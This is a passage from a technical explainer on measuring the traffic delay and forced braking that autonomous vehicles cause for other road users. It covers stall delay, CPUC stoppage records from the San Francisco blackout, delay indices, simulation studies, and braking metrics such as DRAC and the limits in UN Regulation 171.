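Before a vehicle enters the road network, its speed ratio is zero, so it accumulates one second of delay for every second it waits. The same applies after a vehicle leaves its permitted route and fails its trip. This rule stops a policy from improving its score by abandoning difficult trips, but it also makes the penalty depend on the length of the window. A failure two minutes into a ten-minute window adds eight minutes of delay, while the same failure in an hour-long window adds 58 minutes.

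Waiting vehicles matter most when a queue extends beyond the observed area. If an autonomous vehicle stalls at the far end of the example street while 600 cars an hour arrive behind it, and each takes up 7 m, the queue fills the 900 m street in about 13 minutes. Later arrivals wait in the streets beyond, and a count that stops at the entrance excludes them.

Olstam and colleagues address the problem with a second metric, the *served demand ratio*, which is the share of travellers who reach their destination within the analysis period. Their average travel time includes only finished trips, so it could fall if the slowest vehicles don't finish. They warn that when the ratio is well below 1, the other metrics understate congestion because some of it occurs after the period ends. They advise choosing a period long enough for nearly everyone to arrive, at least in the baseline.

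The measured delay depends on where measurement ends as well as when. At a detector 500 m along the street, slow cruising has delayed each follower by 8.3 s, only 1.7 s more than gentle braking. At 900 m, the difference between the two is 8.3 s. If the slow cruiser continues onto another street of the same length with the same drivers behind it, the difference grows to 23.3 s.

### What a red light does to a delay

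Now suppose the street ends at a traffic light that turns green 12 s after a follower would have arrived in free flow. The driver would have waited 12 s anyway, so arriving 4.2 s late under sharp braking or 6.7 s late under gentle braking only shortens the wait, and the driver leaves at the same time. Under slow cruising, the driver arrives 15 s late, 3 s after the light has changed. If we ignore the time it takes to pull away, the delay beyond the light is zero for both kinds of braking and 3 s for slow cruising.

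It is tempting to conclude that small delays in cities don't matter because the next red light absorbs them. But a driver who is 6.7 s late may also miss a green light. Take a light that is green for 45 s and red for 45 s, with no queue, and suppose that a driver is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle. The effect of gentle braking beyond the light is then as follows:

| Share of drivers | What happens | Delay beyond the light |
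|---|---|---|
| 43% | They would have met a red light and still do | None |
| 7% | They would have met the end of a red light but now arrive on green | Up to 6.7 s |
| 43% | They would have met a green light and still do | 6.7 s |
| 7% | They would have caught the end of a green light but now miss it | 45 to 52 s |

The mean delay is still 6.7 s, because the light holds up late drivers for as long on average as punctual ones. But the light changes how the delay is distributed. Almost half the drivers lose no time, and one in fourteen loses most of a minute. Measuring only up to the light gives the average with less effort, but continuing past it also shows which drivers lost the most time. These figures assume that arrivals are evenly spread, which is an idealisation. Where a city times its lights so that traffic arrives on green, fewer drivers have a wait that can absorb the delay.

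### When the vehicle does not move

A stalled vehicle causes far more delay than any of the three example policies. Suppose that it blocks a single lane for $H$ seconds while $q$ cars a second arrive behind it, and that nobody can get past or turn round. The queue grows to $qH$ cars. When the vehicle finally moves, cars leave the queue at a rate $s$ while others still join, so the queue shrinks by $s-q$ cars a second and clears after a further $qH/(s-q)$ seconds. Every car in the queue loses one second per second. The total delay is therefore the area of a triangle whose height is the longest queue and whose base is the time the queue lasts:

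$$D = \frac{1}{2}\,qH\left(H + \frac{qH}{s-q}\right) = \frac{qH^2}{2\,(1-q/s)}$$

If 600 cars arrive per hour and 1,740 per hour can leave, a 30 s stop causes about 114 vehicle-seconds of delay, a two-minute stop about 1,830, and a ten-minute stop about 45,800, or nearly 13 vehicle-hours. A stop five times as long causes 25 times the delay because it catches more cars and holds each one longer.

The formula gives an upper limit on delay for streets where drivers can get out from behind the stopped vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stopped in the right-hand lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. During the first 2 minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove round it without incident, probably losing a few seconds each. In contrast, Motor1 reported that a woman was stuck behind two Waymos for 50 minutes, through ten green lights,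 with a line of cars behind her. The length of a robotaxi's stop is therefore a poor guide to the delay it causes unless one also knows how many drivers were behind it and whether they could get out.

### What the official records count

The most detailed official rules for recording such stops come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services in the state. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a *stoppage event* as a stop that lasts at least a set time and in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help, including guidance from a remote worker. Waiting at a red light, yielding and picking up passengers do not count. The duration runs from when the vehicle stops, even if the stop began as routine, until it moves again.

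For each stop of two minutes or more in passenger service, the company has to report when it began and ended, where it happened, and whether the vehicle blocked a traffic lane, a junction, public transport or emergency crews. Shorter stops get no individual entry, however many cars are waiting behind the robotaxi. For all stops of 30 s or more, the company reports monthly fleet-wide figures, including the mean and median time to resolution. It does not have to report how many vehicles were behind the robotaxi or how much time they lost, which is understandable, since the commission's stated purpose is passenger safety.

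Companies and the city disagreed over the threshold and the definition. Waymo and its competitors Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only vehicles that staff had to retrieve in person, arguing that many other stops do not indicate a problem. San Francisco thought that every call for remote help could be useful. The choice matters in events such as the blackout of 20 December 2025, which hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before going. From about 5 pm the requests far exceeded their usual volume, and some cars waited at dark junctions.

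Waymo (2026) reported to the commission that its vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 pm. It had 829 vehicles in the affected area for at least part of that time. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. If the rules had covered only cars retrieved in person, the count would have been at most 64.

At a minimum of two minutes each, the 1,593 stops total at least 53 hours. That is how long the robotaxis were stopped, not how long they delayed other drivers, and Waymo objects to using the count to measure its effect on traffic. It says some stops had other causes, such as congestion or another stationary vehicle ahead, and some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. It also says nobody can be certain the remote help was necessary without an expert review of each case. These objections to the count are fair, though most could be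 resolved with better data. A judge had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's reply gave no durations.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The records come from the people affected, through calls to the city's emergency and information lines, fire department reports and transit operators. In seven incidents, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. The agency says the true numbers are much higher because its staff put running the service ahead of filling in reports.

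| Record | What it counts | Number | Durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Stops of 2 minutes or more with outside help, in the blackout area, noon to 11 pm | 1,593 | None given |
| SFMTA | Separate incidents reported to the city, 2 pm to midnight | 42 | A few delays to others, including 41 minutes for a transit vehicle and 40 for an ambulance |

The two counts differ by a factor of 38, and neither measures delay in vehicle-seconds. They also lack a baseline. The traffic lights would have been dark and the streets jammed even without robotaxis, and SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the robotaxis' effect from that of the dark lights. Complaints about holiday traffic have the same problem. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that San Francisco's mayor contacted the state about Waymos making already bad traffic worse on 4 July 2026.

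Records from ordinary days also exist, but outsiders can see little of them. According to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, updated in August 2026, the commission is still reviewing Waymo's requests to keep parts of its reports confidential, and the public versions omit the disputed fields. San Francisco says it cannot see how long the stops lasted or where they happened. For Zoox, the website Platform Aeronaut, which imports the public files, shows 935 records of driverless stoppage incidents and 50,433 records of driverless trips from April to June 2026. That is one stoppage record for every 54 trip records, though the trip records include trips that passengers requested but never took. This rate does not measure delay to following drivers, because a two-minute stop at the kerb with nobody behind it delays none of them.

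### Rare stops, means and medians

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo told CNN that incidents with its robotaxis are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Even if that is true, stalls can account for much of the delay. If 1,000 drivers each follow a sharply braking vehicle once and all goes well, they lose 4.2 s each. If one of them is instead stuck for 50 minutes, the median loss is still 4.2 s, but the mean rises to 7.2 s, which reverses the ranking of the two policies because gentle braking has a mean of 6.7 s.

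Reporting only the median hides the stall. The mean includes it but is hard to measure. A trial with 500 followers has a 61% chance of containing no such stall, in which case the measured mean would be 4.2 s. Estimating the mean with a standard error of half a second would require some 36,000 followers, and more in practice, since a stalled vehicle usually traps several people at once. Short simulator tests are therefore almost useless for measuring delay from stalls. It is better to estimate the rate and length of stalls separately, from fleet records, and add their contribution to the delay from ordinary driving.

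For the same reason, it helps that California asks for both the mean and the median time to resolution. Suppose that 96 stops in 100 end after 3 minutes and the other four, which need someone to retrieve the car, last 40 minutes. The median is 3 minutes and the mean is about 4.5, a gap that shows a few stops lasted much longer. Those four stops make up 36% of the total stopped time. Because delay grows with the square of the duration, they would cause 88% of the vehicle-seconds of delay if the same traffic arrived behind every stop and nobody could get away. The true share would be lower, since drivers find ways out of a long blockage. The durations are invented, but about 4% of stops in the blackout did end with a retrieval. Calculating the delay requires the individual durations and the traffic behind each stop, so the mean and median are not enough.

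### What a delay figure leaves out

Judged by delay alone, sharp braking is the best of the three example policies. It delays each follower 2.5 s less than gentle braking because the vehicle stays at full speed for longer before it brakes, so a policy tuned only to minimise delay would learn to brake late. But sharp braking also makes the driver behind brake four times as hard, and that driver is unlikely to think the 2.5 s saved is worth it.

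Average delay is also a poor measure of whether people can rely on their arrival time. A driver who always loses 7 s can leave 7 s earlier, but leaving a few seconds earlier is not enough for one who usually loses 4 s and is occasionally stuck for 50 minutes. Someone with a train to catch may have to allow for that long delay even though it hardly ever happens. Percentiles help, but even the 99th percentile, the delay that only one driver in a hundred exceeds, does not reflect a stall that traps one driver in a thousand.

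A total in vehicle-seconds weights every vehicle equally. If a bus carrying 40 people is delayed by 41 minutes, they lose 27 hours between them, but the bus adds no more to the total than a car with one occupant delayed for as long. The ambulance's 40 minutes count for as much as the combined delay of 160 drivers who each follow the slow cruiser down the street once. Olstam and colleagues also calculate person-hours, and they report results separately for pedestrians, cyclists and each type of vehicle, with automated vehicles apart from conventional ones. A city can then set stricter limits for the groups it wants to protect. Some of the people who lose time are not on the road. During the blackout, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

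## Delay indices relative to free-flow travel time

Losing 15 s matters more on a one-minute drive than on a half-hour one. The *delay index* takes account of this by dividing the time a trip took by its free-flow travel time. With $T$ for the actual time and $F$ for the free-flow time, the index is

$$I = \frac{T}{F}$$

An index of 1 means no delay, and 1.25 means the trip took a quarter longer than on an empty road. Traffic agencies call the same ratio the *travel time index*. *Dynamic Graph Configuration with Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicle Trajectories* (Gunarathna, Xie and colleagues, 2019) calls it the *deviation from free-flow travel time*, which is slightly misleading because a trip with no deviation scores 1 rather than 0.

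The index is easy to confuse with the *travel rate*, which is the time taken per kilometre or mile and needs no reference speed. It is also easy to confuse with delay as a share of free-flow time, which equals $I - 1$. TomTom's *Traffic Index* (2026) reports congestion as a percentage relative to free-flowing traffic, so a TomTom figure of 25% corresponds to an index of about 1.25. For the example street, the figures are:

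| Policy | Follower's travel time | Travel rate | Delay index | Delay as a share of free-flow time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 66.7 s | 74 s/km | 1.11 | 11% |
| Sharp braking | 64.2 s | 71 s/km | 1.07 | 7% |
| Slow cruising | 75 s | 83 s/km | 1.25 | 25% |

Following the slow cruiser delays a driver about as much as an ordinary American rush hour. The US Federal Highway Administration's *2024 Urban Congestion Trends* gives an average rush-hour index of 1.27 for 52 large metropolitan areas, which means a trip that takes 20 minutes in free-flowing traffic takes just over 25. The agency also publishes a *planning time index*, the 95th-percentile travel time divided by the free-flow time, which was 1.94. Someone willing to be late about once a month should therefore allow nearly 39 minutes for the same trip.

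British statisticians prefer delay per mile. According to *Travel time measures for local 'A' roads* (2026), drivers on these roads in England lost an average of 41.5 s per mile in 2025. At the average speed of 24 mph, a mile takes 150 s, so the equivalent index is about 1.38. Drivers behind the slow cruiser lose about 27 s per mile.

### What the division gains and loses

The main advantage of the index is that it can compare trips of different lengths. A follower loses 15 s behind the slow cruiser over 900 m and 150 s over 9 km, but the index is 1.25 in both cases. Dong and colleagues do not include such a ratio in their eight metrics. They convert mean delay into a score that falls to one half at 60 s, whatever the length of the trip. On that scale, the shorter trip would score 0.80 and the longer one 0.29, although the policy is the same.

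Dividing by distance or free-flow time also makes busy and quiet periods comparable. In *Evaluation of Arterial Signal Coordination with Commercial Connected Vehicle Data*, Mahmud and Day (2023) analysed 53,656 journeys along a road with eight sets of traffic lights in Dubuque, Iowa. Total delay was lowest in the evening, mainly because there was less traffic. The evening travel rate was comparable to the rate at other times of day, and the index gave very similar results.

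The drawback is that the same delay produces a lower index on a longer trip. The 6.7 s lost to gentle braking gives an index of 1.11 on the 900 m example street but only 1.01 on a 9 km trip. A 50-minute delay gives an index of 51 on the example street and 6 on the longer trip.

The choice of distance can reverse a ranking. Over the stretch where a follower is below 15 m/s, gentle and sharp braking both have an index of 1.50, because the average speed is 10 m/s in both cases. Slow cruising still has an index of 1.25. Gentle braking therefore scores worse than slow cruising on any stretch shorter than 400 m that contains the whole slowdown, and better on any longer one. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Recommended Mobility Measures and Data Elements* (2012) recommends total delay or delay per person for junctions and other single locations, because it is hard to decide what length of road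 an index should cover there. The same advice suits a test of how a vehicle handles one pedestrian crossing.

### Averaging over trips

Suppose one driver follows the slow cruiser for 900 m and takes 75 s instead of 60 s. Another drives 9 km, meets one gentle slowdown and takes 606.7 s instead of 600 s. Their indices are 1.25 and 1.01, which average 1.13. But together the two trips take 681.7 s instead of 660 s, a ratio of only 1.03.

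Both figures are correct. The average of the ratios weights each trip equally, so the short trip dominates it. The ratio of the totals weights each second of free-flow travel equally. It is the better measure of the total delay to other drivers, because its excess over 1, multiplied by the total free-flow time, equals the 21.7 vehicle-seconds lost.

Published indices often use other weights. FHWA's *The Urban Congestion Report (UCR)* weights road sections by vehicle-miles travelled, which matches the ratio of the totals only if all the roads have the same free-flow speed. For example, a driver might follow the slow cruiser down the street and then cover 1.8 km of motorway at 30 m/s without delay. Each part takes 60 s in free flow, so the ratio of the totals is 1.125. Weighting by distance gives 1.08, because the motorway is twice as long as the street. Mahmud and Day weight each route by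 its number of journeys, which gives a plain average over trips.

Some researchers instead count the trips whose index exceeds a threshold. Gunarathna and colleagues simulated New York taxi trips on roads where software could switch the direction of traffic lanes, and reported the share of vehicles with an index above 10. In Midtown Manhattan, this share was 46% when the software coordinated its changes across junctions and 44% when it did not, even though coordination gave the lower average travel time. The two measures can easily favor different systems because a threshold count does not reflect how far above 10 a trip's index is or how long the trip would take in free flow.

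### Which speed counts as free flow

The index depends heavily on the speed that the evaluator treats as free flow. Changing it does not affect how the followers drove, only the number by which their travel time is divided:

| Reference speed | Free-flow time | Gentle braking | Sharp braking | Slow cruising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m/s | 69.2 s | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 15 m/s | 60 s | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
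| 18 m/s | 50 s | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.50 |

Dividing by free-flow travel time doesn't change the ranking of policies on a single street, because the divisor is the same for all of them. The ranking can change if one policy drives on streets where the reference speed is set low and another on streets where it is set high.

The posted speed limit is one candidate for the free-flow speed. Mahmud and Day chose it so that the ideal trip would not require speeding. Limits are easy to look up and explain, but authorities sometimes set them for reasons unrelated to how fast traffic can flow. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute points out that lowering a limit reduces the apparent delay even if traffic has become slower. If the limit on the example street fell from 15 to 13 m/s and nobody changed their driving, the index for slow cruising would fall from 1.25 to 1.08.

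Another candidate is the speed that drivers reach when the road is quiet. FHWA uses the 85th percentile of off-peak speeds over the previous 12 months. The English statistics also use an 85th percentile, but cap it at the national speed limit. An off-peak speed reflects real driving better than a posted limit does, though without a cap it can count driving at the limit as delay. If slow-cruising autonomous vehicles became so common that almost everyone was stuck at 12 m/s even off-peak, the reference would also drop to 12 m/s within a year and the index would return to 1. An evaluator should therefore fix the reference speed before the vehicles arrive.

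A third option is the design speed, the speed for which engineers laid out the road's curves and sight lines. It is often higher than the speed limit, which makes it a poor reference for vehicles that keep to the limit. With a design speed of 18 m/s and a limit of 15 m/s, a driver who travels at the limit on an empty street has an index of 1.20.

A reference speed that is too low produces indices below 1, as in the first row of the table. These correspond to negative delays, which the Texas guide recommends leaving out of the calculation. Raising the index from 0.96 to 1 would hide the slowdown. Capping the speed ratio at each moment, as Dong and colleagues do for delay in seconds, gives gentle braking an index of 1.07 even with a reference speed of 13 m/s.

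Free flow differs from what people expect, whatever speed is used to define it. The English statisticians note that road users judge delay against the conditions they are used to, so a driver on a busy street may not notice an index of 1.11.

### Delay from other causes

Like any comparison with free flow, the index includes delay that the autonomous vehicle did not cause. Gunarathna and colleagues define free flow as driving at the speed limit without slowing for traffic lights, so a driver who waits 45 s at the end of the example street has an index of 1.75 even if no autonomous vehicle is present.

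Subtracting the baseline's index removes the delay that would have happened anyway. If $T^0$ is the follower's travel time in the baseline and $I^0 = T^0/F$ is its index, then

$$I - I^0 = \frac{T - T^0}{F}$$

which is the added delay divided by the free-flow time. Behind the reference driver who delays each follower by 4 s, the index is 1.067. Gentle braking gives 1.111, so the policy adds 0.044. Now suppose that a queue further on adds 60 s to both trips. The indices rise to 2.11 and 2.07, but the difference is still 0.044.

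Dividing one index by the other is less stable. The free-flow time cancels out, leaving $T/T^0$, which is 1.042 without the queue and 1.022 with it. The policy's effect appears about half as large with the queue because the same 2.7 s is added to a longer trip. This ratio is useful when the free-flow time is unknown, and many studies report it as a percentage change in travel time.

Comparing a city's published index before and after robotaxis arrive would still include the effects of other changes in traffic. The average for the 52 American areas rose from 1.24 to 1.27 between 2023 and 2024, an increase two-thirds as large as the effect of gentle braking on the drivers directly behind.

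### Automated lane changing in Hannover

*Exploring the impact of automated vehicles lane-changing behavior on urban network efficiency* shows how a change in driving policy can affect travel times across a district. Pelizza, Orsini and colleagues (2023) used SUMO to simulate part of Hannover with 84 junctions, 46 of them with traffic lights. They raised the share of automated vehicles from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran each case 20 times with typical weekday traffic. The automated vehicles followed other cars exactly as conventional ones did and differed only in how they changed lanes, chiefly by waiting for larger gaps.

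With all vehicles automated, there were 27% fewer lane changes and the average trip took 7.35% longer, or about 21 s. In a separate test with heavier traffic, the network's maximum flow fell by 3.65%. Pelizza and colleagues describe the losses as modest and attribute them to cautious vehicles waiting longer to change lanes.

The baseline here is conventional traffic, so the 7.35% is a change in $T/T^0$, and the 21 s would be a larger share of free-flow time. Every vehicle is automated in that case, so the 7.35% doesn't measure harm to human drivers. In the mixed cases, the automated vehicles had longer average trips than the conventional ones. Travel time still rose with the automated share in a statistical model that controlled for vehicle type, so conventional drivers probably lost time too, but less than the 7.35% suggests.

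How far the result applies to real vehicles depends on the lane-changing settings. The gap-size setting came from an earlier calibration with data from Hyundai's European technical centre, but the other three came from a study that had not checked them against real driving.

Later work has not settled whether automated vehicles lengthen or shorten trips. In *MIXSim* (2026), total travel time falls as the share of connected automated vehicles rises. At a simulated junction, all-human traffic took 20.4 minutes to clear after the last vehicles had entered, while traffic that was at least half automated took under 3.6 minutes. This improvement follows from the assumption that automated vehicles keep shorter time gaps. The recordings that Lyu and colleagues analysed suggest that they keep longer gaps at 10 m/s, a typical city speed, so the simulation is better evidence of what short gaps could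 achieve than of how current vehicles affect traffic.

*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found no difference in human drivers' travel times in a driving simulator as the share of automated trucks changed. It also compared four road layouts, with mean travel times between 57.8 and 59.4 s over 1.5 km. That comparison could rule out only differences of more than about 9%, so it could have missed an effect as large as the one in Hannover.

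In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) used Waymo recordings to study the driver directly affected by a lane change. They examined whether the two drivers cooperate and found that the affected driver faced a conflict between individual and shared interests in about 11% of cases. These findings may help make simulations more realistic, but they do not include a delay to compare with the 21 s.

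### Attainable speed in place of free flow

A vehicle doing 30 km/h may be going as fast as heavy traffic allows, or it may be holding up the vehicles behind it when the road ahead is clear. In *Projected Attainable Speed Space*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the free-flow speed with the speed a vehicle could attain in the surrounding traffic. Their metric, PASS, gives a value at every moment, whereas a delay index for a whole trip can only be calculated once the trip ends. They developed it to help autonomous vehicles avoid needlessly cautious driving.

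To find the attainable speed, PASS imagines the vehicle catching up with the one ahead as quickly as it can. It accelerates, brakes and ends up directly behind the leader at the leader's speed, with no gap at all. The attainable speed is the average speed over this manoeuvre. If the vehicle accelerates and brakes at the same rate $a$ (1.5 m/s² by default) and stays below the speed limit, the formula simplifies to

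$$v_{\text{proj}} = v_{\text{lead}} + \frac{a\,g}{2w + v_{\text{lead}} - v}, \qquad w = \sqrt{a\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_{\text{lead}} - v)^2}$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_{\text{lead}}$ the leader's speed, $g$ the gap between them and $w$ the greatest speed advantage over the leader during the manoeuvre. A second formula adds a period at the speed limit if the vehicle would otherwise exceed it. With nobody ahead, the attainable speed is the limit itself, and with several lanes it is the best average speed that any of them offers.

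The shortfall at time $t$ is $A_t = v_{\text{proj},t} - v_t$. PASS then adjusts it according to whether the vehicle is making use of the opportunity to speed up:

$$\text{PASS}_t = A_t\,\bigl[\,1 + \tanh\bigl(k\,(A_t - A_{t-1})\bigr)\bigr]$$

Lower values are better. The bracketed term lies between 0 and 2, so a growing shortfall can count up to double and a shrinking one can count for almost nothing. The coefficient $k$ is 0.700 when the vehicle is slower than the attainable speed and −0.417 otherwise. The second value is negative so that an improvement still lowers the score when $A_t$ is negative. Zhao and colleagues score a whole trip by averaging PASS over time.

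The researchers tested PASS in a driving simulator with 43 people, who had to change lanes to get round a broken-down vehicle, leave for a service area or join a motorway. They often did this beside a line of slow cars whose drivers sometimes closed up to block them. In each of ten lane-change events, the researchers ranked the participants by average PASS and by travel time. The squared rank correlation (R²) between the two averaged 0.913, compared with 0.269 for an existing metric based on relative speed and distance.

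The fit is good, but Zhao and colleagues chose the two values of $k$ to maximise agreement with travel time in the same ten events, so PASS still needs a test on new ones. The correlation also uses ranks, so it shows that PASS puts drivers in roughly the right order, but not that it can estimate how many seconds they lost.

PASS also scores only the vehicle itself. In one event, the participant with the best PASS score and the shortest travel time stayed in the emptier lane until the last moment, passed almost the whole line of slow cars and cut in directly behind the first one. This was efficient for the participant but moved every car behind it back one place.

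When applied directly to a follower, the formula counts a safe gap as inefficiency, because it takes the leader's speed as given and measures the room the follower has left in front. A driver behind the slow cruiser at 12 m/s, with the 21 m gap that Newell's model implies for cars 5 m long, has an attainable speed of 14.3 m/s and therefore a PASS of 2.3 m/s. A driver tailgating at 5 m at the same speed has a PASS of only 1.4 m/s.

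Measuring the slow cruiser's effect on these drivers would require taking the leader's speed from a counterfactual run. If the reference driver travels at 15 m/s, which is also the limit, the attainable speed becomes 15 m/s and both followers have a shortfall of 3 m/s. Over 75 s, they lose 225 m, the same distance that gives the 15 s of added delay. With a steady leader, the corrected metric is therefore the time-loss calculation in different units. It could be more informative where speeds and gaps keep changing, but the values of $k$ would need recalibrating because they come from drivers changing lanes, not following a car.

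## Forced deceleration: how hard and how long followers brake

Of the three example policies, sharp braking delays followers the least but makes them brake the hardest. *Forced deceleration* is slowing that a follower would not have done in the baseline. Several measures of it exist, and they often give conflicting results.

### Strength, speed lost, duration and frequency

*Peak deceleration* is the follower's hardest braking. *Total speed lost* is the deceleration added up over time, so a follower that slows from 15 to 5 m/s, speeds back up to 15 and slows to 5 again has lost 20 m/s. The *rate of hard braking events* is how often deceleration stays above a threshold for at least a minimum time, usually per vehicle-kilometre.

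The *duration of forced deceleration* is the time a follower spends decelerating beyond a threshold, minus the same time in the baseline. With $a(t)$ for the follower's acceleration, $\theta$ for the threshold and a superscript 0 for the baseline, it is

$$\Delta B_\theta = B_\theta - B_\theta^0, \qquad B_\theta = \int \mathbf{1}[\,a(t) < -\theta\,]\,dt$$

The term under the integral is 1 while the follower decelerates harder than $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so $B_\theta$ is a number of seconds.

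This duration seems to have no standard definition. None of the eight metrics that Dong and colleagues use measures how long vehicles brake, and VehicleArena's measures of burden on other vehicles leave out braking. A study therefore has to state its choice of threshold and subtraction. Another study might reasonably start timing when the follower's brake lights come on.

The baseline here is the reference driver who delays each follower by 4 s. A driver who slows from 15 to 5 m/s at Jin's comfortable 1.67 m/s², then speeds up again at the same rate, causes exactly that delay. For each follower, the figures are:

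| Driver ahead | Peak deceleration | Total speed lost | Time beyond 0.5 m/s² | Time beyond 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 1 m/s² | 10 m/s | 10 s | 0 s |
| Sharp braking | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Slow cruising | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s | 3 s | 0 s |
| Reference driver | 1.67 m/s² | 10 m/s | 6 s | 0 s |

With a threshold of 0.5 m/s², the harshest braking scores best on duration. Gentle braking raises the duration 4 s above the baseline, whereas sharp braking lowers it to 3.5 s below and so counts as an improvement. For a given drop in speed, braking twice as hard takes half as long, so a policy tuned to minimise this duration would learn to brake as hard as possible.

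A threshold of 3 m/s² reverses the ranking. Sharp braking now adds 2.5 s, while the other two policies score zero, the same as an empty road. Reporting duration at both thresholds, or alongside peak deceleration, avoids both problems. If a single number is necessary, integrating squared deceleration over time gives hard braking more weight even though it ends sooner. The totals are 40 m²/s³ for sharp braking, 10 for gentle braking and 3 for slow cruising.

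Subtracting the baseline can also hide braking that happens in a different place. If a follower would have braked for 6 s at the crossing, but instead brakes for 6 s further on because the autonomous vehicle hesitates at an empty junction, the difference in braking time is zero.

### Counting hard braking events

Dong and colleagues count a hard braking event when a vehicle moving faster than 0.5 m/s decelerates at more than 3 m/s² for at least 0.3 s. Under sharp braking, each of the four followers has one such event, and together they drive 3.6 km, so the rate is 1.1 events per vehicle-kilometre. Also counting undisturbed vehicles would lower this rate, just as it lowers mean delay.

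In their tests, a braking score of 1 means no hard braking, and a score of 0.5 means 5 hard-braking events per vehicle-kilometre. A simple controller built on the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.82. Three learned driving policies scored much lower: LEAD 0.45, UniAD 0.33 and Alpamayo 0.31. These scores correspond to about 1 event per vehicle-kilometre for the simple controller and 11 for Alpamayo. The conversion is approximate because the researchers averaged scores rather than rates.

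This large gap doesn't show how much braking the learned policies forced on others, because the count includes the tested vehicles' own braking, and in half of the results the tested policy drove every vehicle. The simple controller also had the advantage of receiving other vehicles' exact positions from the simulator, while the learned policies had to work from sensor data.

An event count also depends on when one event ends and the next begins. If a follower brakes at 3.2 m/s², eases off briefly to 2.8 m/s² and then brakes harder again, a detector with only a threshold counts two events. Yang and colleagues use the same threshold and minimum time in VehicleArena, but their detector resets only when deceleration falls below 1.5 m/s², so it would count one. They use it to alert a simulated passenger that the passenger's own car has braked hard, not to measure the effect on drivers behind.

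Every event counts the same, however severe. A driver who brakes at 3.1 m/s² for 0.3 s loses less than 1 m/s and may hardly notice, while one who makes an emergency stop at 9 m/s² for 3 s loses 27 m/s.

### Predicting the braking that a manoeuvre demands

All of these measures describe braking that has already happened. To judge a lane change before anyone reacts to it, researchers calculate how hard the driver behind will need to brake. The usual measure is the *deceleration rate to avoid a crash*, or DRAC. If the follower is closing in at speed $\Delta v$ and the gap between the bumpers is $g$, then

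$$\text{DRAC} = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2g}$$

A follower braking at a constant rate $b$ gets $(\Delta v)^2/2b$ closer to the vehicle ahead before their speeds match. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the value of $b$ at which that distance equals the gap. If an autonomous vehicle cuts in 20 m ahead of a follower and is 5 m/s slower, DRAC is 25/40, or 0.63 m/s². If it cuts in 10 m ahead, DRAC is 1.25 m/s².

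Both figures look mild because DRAC assumes that the follower brakes at once and is content to end up touching the bumper ahead. More realistic assumptions give much higher values. The table takes a follower at 15 m/s and a vehicle cutting in at 10 m/s:

| Assumption about the follower | Braking needed at 20 m | Braking needed at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once, stops just short of contact (DRAC) | 0.63 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |
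| Reacts after 1.4 s, stops just short of contact | 0.96 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |
| Reacts after 1.4 s, always keeps a 1 s gap | 4.2 m/s² | Impossible |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 7 m/s² | 29 m/s² |

The last row assumes a desired speed of 15 m/s, a desired headway of 1.5 s, a standstill gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration of 1.67 m/s². No car can brake at 29 m/s². The model produces this value because it brakes to restore the full desired gap immediately, which real drivers don't do. A simulation with these followers could therefore show hard braking behind a lane change when a human driver would only have lifted off the accelerator.

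DRAC also assumes that the vehicle ahead holds its speed, so it works better for cut-ins than for braking. In the sharp-braking example, DRAC for the first follower never exceeds 1.4 m/s², although that follower brakes at 4 m/s². Under gentle braking, DRAC peaks at 0.11 m/s², about a ninth of the actual deceleration.

DRAC is zero when the follower is no faster than the vehicle ahead, which was the case in 51.2% of the 745,540 frames of car-following on a Chinese expressway that Laughter (2026) analysed in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*. Laughter proposes instead estimating risk from how close the two vehicles would come if the leader suddenly braked, given the follower's acceleration at the time. This risk was above zero in 98.8% of those frames. However, it measures a follower's exposure to braking that may never happen, so it cannot replace a measure of braking that an autonomous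 vehicle has caused.

### A legal limit on other people's braking

Under the original 2024 text of UN Regulation 171, a lane change must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel behind the car that moves in. The regulation covers systems that steer and brake while a human driver supervises, not driverless vehicles. The calculation normally allows the approaching driver 1.4 s to react after the manoeuvre starts. This falls to 0.4 s if the system has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle during at least one second of sideways movement beforehand.

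For the cut-in at 10 m/s ahead of a follower at 15 m/s, the minimum distance with the longer reaction time is 21.2 m. The follower closes 7 m while reacting and 4.2 m while braking at 3 m/s², and one second's travel at 10 m/s adds 10 m. A cut-in at 20 m therefore just fails, even though its DRAC is only 0.63 m/s². With the shorter reaction time, the minimum falls to 16.2 m and the same cut-in passes. At motorway speeds of 25 and 30 m/s, the minimum with the longer reaction time rises to 36 m because one second's travel adds 25 m instead of 10 m.

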